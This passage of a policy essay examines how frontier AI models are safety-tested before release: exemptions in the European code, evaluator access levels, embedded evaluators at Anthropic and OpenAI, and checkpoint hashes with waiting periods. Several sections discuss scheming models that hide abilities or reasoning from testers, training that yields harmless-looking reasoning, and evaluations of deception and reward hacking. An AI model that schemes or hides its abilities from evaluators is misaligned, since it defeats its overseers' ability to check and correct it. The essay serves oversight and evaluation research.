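To use the second exemption, the company must show, among other things, that the new model scores at most negligibly higher than the old one on lightweight tests of general and dangerous abilities. This is a reasonable way to avoid pointless work on small updates, but lightweight tests are prone to the failures that critics complain about. OpenAI's near-final o1 scored below o1-preview on every set of hacking challenges, probably in part because it followed instructions less well. The comparison also covers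 general ability, so the near-final o1 might not have qualified overall, but its low hacking scores would have helped.

There may not be enough evaluators for everyone to follow the code's example. Suppose ten companies each release four major models a year (an invented number), and each model needs a separate 20-day assessment for each of the four risks that the code always covers: weapons, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. That makes 160 assessments and 3,200 days of work, enough to occupy about 14 teams working 230 days a year. OpenAI has already used METR and Apollo Research repeatedly as outside testers.

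### Changes to the model after testing

The code requires a company to describe the versions it is putting on the market and explain how scores compare across them, rather than simply to test the exact checkpoint it will release. The company must also update its report if later changes, such as further post-training, new tools or more computing at run time, seriously weaken its argument that the risks are acceptable. If it makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a new assessment before customers get the changed model.

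Under this rule, OpenAI could not have settled the argument over o1 by calling the late training "incremental". It would have had to decide whether that training materially changed the model's abilities, and the AI Office could have asked for the evidence. But OpenAI would still make the first judgment, and it could easily misjudge the effect of a change it had not tested.

Customers and critics would not necessarily learn much more than they did in 2024, because companies give the AI Office their full reports but have to publish only summaries, and only where necessary. The office can therefore check disputed ratings that outsiders still cannot check.

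A less noticed provision, which applies after release, may help outsiders more. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market, that version's written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. A company normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. Evaluators could then recheck a disputed rating, such as o3's in biology, while the model was still in use, although a mistaken release might already have begun to cause harm.

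### State laws and voluntary standards

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law does not set a level of elicitation or a minimum testing time. Its rule on modified models is relevant to disputes over which version was tested, but developers have considerable freedom to decide what counts as substantial. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports.

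Disclosure laws can matter if they make companies keep their promises. California can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own published framework. Had the law applied in 2024, Steven Adler's complaint that OpenAI was not testing fine-tuned versions might have been a matter for the state's attorney general. But a company facing fines for broken promises has a reason to promise less, and OpenAI dropped its fine-tuning commitment even without that pressure.

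Evaluators have written a standard, AEF-1 (2025), which sets minimum conditions for outside assessments. According to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the standard describes at least 20 business days as often necessary for substantially new systems. The group behind AEF-1 also recommends that evaluators be able to fine-tune a model if its users can. This is a sensible minimum, but it would not cover the risk that someone steals and fine-tunes the weights of a model that ordinary users cannot fine-tune.

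### How much access an evaluator needs

Twenty days of testing with the wrong access may be less useful than ten with the right access. The code refers to "adequate" and "appropriate" access without fully defining either. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed three levels of access that companies and evaluators could use to agree on specifics, with each level including everything in the one before it.

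| | Access level 1 | Access level 2 | Access level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Send prompts, read the model's reasoning, test earlier checkpoints and a helpful-only version, switch filters off | Fine-tune on custom data, change how the model picks its words, see the probability of each output token | Inspect and change the model's internal states, fine-tune toward a custom objective |
| Information | System prompt, available tools, general facts about training data, statements about internal results | Nonpublic tool settings, run-time settings, detailed descriptions of internal tests | Full internal reports and transcripts, scaffold design, detailed contents of training data |
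| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Possible use | Minor updates or low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

Level 2 includes nonpublic settings for tools, so it would probably provide the tool formats that METR lacked when it tested o1. It would probably also include the ability to fine-tune. The access METR listed for GPT-5.6 Sol was mostly level 1, though it addressed many of the earlier complaints.

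Charnock and colleagues treat level 1 as the minimum for a frontier model under the code. Its time requirement is demanding. The access windows they found ranged from none before release to 20 business days, with some under a week, and they knew of no company that had given outsiders longer. They argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests, build a special scaffold or rerun tests that failed. This seems a little too pessimistic, since METR adapted its scaffold for o1-preview in a few days, but METR also thought it had left a large gap.

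Deeper access can partly make up for a short window. If evaluators can see the probability that a model gives to each possible answer, they don't have to estimate it from repeated attempts. On a set of questions, the variance in a single answer has two parts:

**total variance = variance of pᵢ across questions + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)**

Here pᵢ is the chance that the model answers question i correctly. Reading the probabilities directly removes the second part. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and the model has a 60% chance on half of them and a 10% chance on the rest, for an average of 35%. The standard error is about 4.8 points with one attempt at each question and 2.5 points with the probabilities. The one-sided 95% margin (1.645 standard errors) therefore falls from about 8 points to 4, as it would with about four times as many questions.

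This method suits multiple-choice tests much better than hacking tasks, where success depends on hundreds of steps and no single output probability gives the answer. It also reduces only sampling error, so an evaluator with a poor scaffold would get a more precise estimate of a score that was too low.

Companies have reasons to hesitate before granting evaluators deeper access. Charnock and colleagues note that output probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and that evaluators who fine-tune a dangerous version of the model create data and methods that others could misuse. Companies can reduce these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, limiting what each evaluator can see and logging what evaluators do. But someone has to set up these protections and supervise the work, and a company close to a launch may struggle to spare the staff.

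Longer testing windows can also worsen the complaint that evaluators tested the wrong version. If they start 20 business days before release, the model may change so much that they test something quite different from the released version. Freezing the model instead delays the launch by up to four weeks. Starting early and repeating a sample of tests on the launch candidate would shorten the delay, but Charnock and colleagues' levels do not require it.

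### Testing before internal use

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that public release, on which all these arrangements focus, often isn't the moment that matters. Staff may misuse a powerful model inside the company, a misaligned model may cause harm while it works there, and someone may steal the weights before release. METR agreed that testing before release prevents many harms, but wanted companies to test earlier, forecast abilities before training and strengthen security throughout.

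If a company gives outside testers four more weeks before release while its own staff use the model, the testers get better results, but the risk from internal use continues during that time. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying public release without also delaying development and internal use. Its examples include Anthropic's decision to keep Claude Mythos from the public for at least four months. Such a delay gives the company longer sole use of its best model, which is an advantage if the model helps with AI research.

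Existing rules cover internal use only loosely. The European code calls for lighter tests throughout development, at points the company chooses and justifies, but ties the full assessment to the model's market release. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Neither rule gives outsiders a fixed period to test a model before staff start using it, and regulators may not know the model exists.

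METR does some of its work independently of model launches, including a Frontier Risk Report it published in May 2026. Evaluators who report on a fixed schedule don't have to rush to meet a release date, but they may miss a new model that comes into wide use within a company between two reports.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outsiders examine the training itself to help detect scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Testers can catch a scheming model if it makes careless moves or if they understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do elsewhere. A final checkpoint escapes detection only if it is careful and its reasoning is hard to understand. Neither may be true of an earlier checkpoint yet, so testers might detect scheming halfway through training but miss it at the end.

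Apollo describes three kinds of assessment that outsiders could do:

- In a checkpoint evaluation, they test versions saved during training, or the developer runs their tests for them and returns the transcripts.
- In a data inspection, they examine the examples, training tasks and reward signals that shaped the model.
- In a process review, they study a log of what the developer noticed during training and what it changed in response.

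The third kind addresses repeated training against alarming reasoning. A developer might see such reasoning, train the model on examples of nicer reasoning, and repeat this whenever the alarming kind returns. Each step may be sensible, but after enough rounds the developer has in effect trained the model to produce reasoning that looks harmless. A tester who reads only the final model's reasoning cannot tell how often this happened.

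A process review would also have been useful in the argument over o1, because a log of the last weeks of training would have shown what OpenAI changed after testing and why. That is better evidence than the description "near-final". The log would not have shown how much the changes raised the hacking scores.

These assessments can run alongside training, so Apollo expects them not to delay releases. Secrecy is the larger cost. A company can protect bulk data, such as millions of training examples, by keeping it on its own machines and limiting how much leaves them. But an evaluator who learns a valuable training method in one conversation can't unlearn it, and the company has to rely on nondisclosure agreements. Apollo also admits that nobody has yet caught a real schemer in the wild, so nobody knows exactly which tests would work. (Apollo plans to carry out such assessments itself, which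 gives it an interest in their becoming standard.)

Assessments during a training run address the risk that a model hides its abilities, but they do little about ordinary under-elicitation. A model that hides nothing would still score too low at every checkpoint if its scaffold suited it poorly.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Most of this work requires unusually deep access, and two companies agreed to provide some in the fall of 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access much like its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Other outside evaluators of its models have less access and more limited rights to publish.

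METR's position is somewhat weaker than the bank comparison suggests. Its staff are there because Anthropic invited them, whereas a bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers and can't be sent away by the bank. The terms are still clearly better than those for GPT-5.6 Sol, under which OpenAI could legally have blocked a conclusion that relied on private information.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised on September 12 to give outside evaluators employee-level access too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced a pilot with four organizations.

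| Organization | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; a second test of monitoring is tentatively planned | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run, access and resources |
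| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | The model's internal workings, to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

Depending on the project, the assessors can use unreleased checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring records, and can talk to the researchers responsible. In January, Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators testing a closed model with full access to its internal states. If Goodfire gets such access, as its task suggests it will, there will be a case within a year of that finding.

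Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot and thought OpenAI had chosen good partners, but objected that it did not fulfill Altman's promise. Each of these assessors gets access for an agreed purpose, while an employee can follow a suspicion from one project to another. OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz found that plausible, but he noticed that the company did not mention Altman's stronger pledge, and he hoped the pilot would lead to full access. He also thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described the program as much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

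The objection is fair. Limited access makes sense for a first trial, particularly when outsiders will see some of the industry's most valuable secrets. But evaluators who can examine only what they have agreed to examine are poorly placed to find anything unexpected.

Publication rules matter as much as access. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to the agreement.

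That right was soon useful. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The limits might prevent Apollo from determining whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Readers at least know about the limits before the reports appear, whereas in 2024 they learned only afterward that OpenAI had tested an earlier version of o1.

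Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's September principles for assessors also include time for the company to fix problems before findings are published. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, which attackers could exploit as soon as they read about them. It makes less sense for a finding that a test was too weak, because publishing that early doesn't help attackers.

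Embedded staff could do much to address the complaints about testing time and tested checkpoints. They have weeks or months to work, often without a launch date to meet, and they can see which checkpoint produced which result. But OpenAI's four assessments are mainly about monitoring and alignment, meaning whether models do what their developers intend. None is designed to check whether OpenAI was right to place a model below High in biology, hacking or self-improvement. The pilot described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* comes closest, since it will review the quality of the company's own tests, but those are alignment tests. The question of whether Sol was below High in self-improvement could therefore remain unresolved.

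### Fingerprints and waiting periods

In November 2026, annawang proposed that developers commit to filing a fingerprint of each new checkpoint with an auditor, then waiting a fixed number of days before using the checkpoint internally for anything except safety testing. The wait might begin at 10 days and rise to 90 as problems become harder to find.

The fingerprint is a hash, a short string calculated from the model's weights. The same weights always give the same hash, and changing even one weight gives a completely different one. The auditor can store the hash without seeing the model. If a dispute arises later, the developer can rerun the calculation in front of the auditor to prove which version it filed on which day.

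The developer could keep training a checkpoint during the wait, because the proposal restricts only use of the model. annawang allowed this partly because a ban on further training would encourage companies to save fewer checkpoints for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for instance to counter a model already causing damage.

The rule would apply only to models that are substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait and that exceed some minimum level of ability. This would spare developers many needless delays. But someone would still have to measure a model's ability quickly to decide whether it needs slower testing, which is the original problem. If poor elicitation made a new model look no better than the old one, the new model would skip the wait. annawang suggests a penalty for developers who get this comparison wrong,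 which might make them more careful with close cases.

Hashes would have prevented much of the confusion over o1. If OpenAI had listed one hash beside its hacking results and another beside its refusal tests, readers would have seen that the results came from different checkpoints. But a hash can't show that two versions are "nearly identical". One more minute of training changes the hash completely, and so does compressing the model to make it cheaper to run, even if neither changes what the model can do. A hash of the weights also doesn't cover the system prompt, tools or filters.

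Outsiders also have to know that the model with the filed hash is the one in use. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, points out that outsiders currently can't confirm this, or even that a test transcript is complete. Tang compares AI models with operating systems, which outsiders can rebuild to check that the components match the published hashes. Nobody can cheaply retrain a frontier model to see whether it comes out the same, so an auditor would need access to the company's servers, or hardware that could certify which weights it was running.

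Anthropic has begun a simpler trial. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. annawang's broader rule would block every internal use except safety testing. If Anthropic counts calendar days, the wait includes 10 business days, half as long as the European code's example and as long as METR had with Opus 5.5.

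For the developer, the cost is that its staff always work with a slightly older model. If time horizons double every four months, or about 120 days, then

**horizon of the usable model ÷ horizon of the newest model = 2^(−wait in days / 120)**

With a 10-day wait, staff have a model with about 94% of the newest model's horizon. The figure falls to 92% with a 14-day wait and 59% with a 90-day wait. This calculation treats progress as smooth, although a single new model can bring a large jump, and it ignores the time between checkpoints. Still, it suggests that a company could accept a two-week wait fairly easily, while a three-month wait would put it at a serious disadvantage against rivals that didn't have to wait.

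No fixed period will suit every model. Ten days may be unnecessary for a modest update and far too short for a new kind of agent that works on one task for a week. A minimum wait stops a company from shortening the tests to meet a launch date, which OpenAI staff complained about with GPT-4o, but it doesn't ensure that the time is used well. A developer could run its tests on the first day with the first scaffold that worked, file the results and do no more testing before the wait ended.
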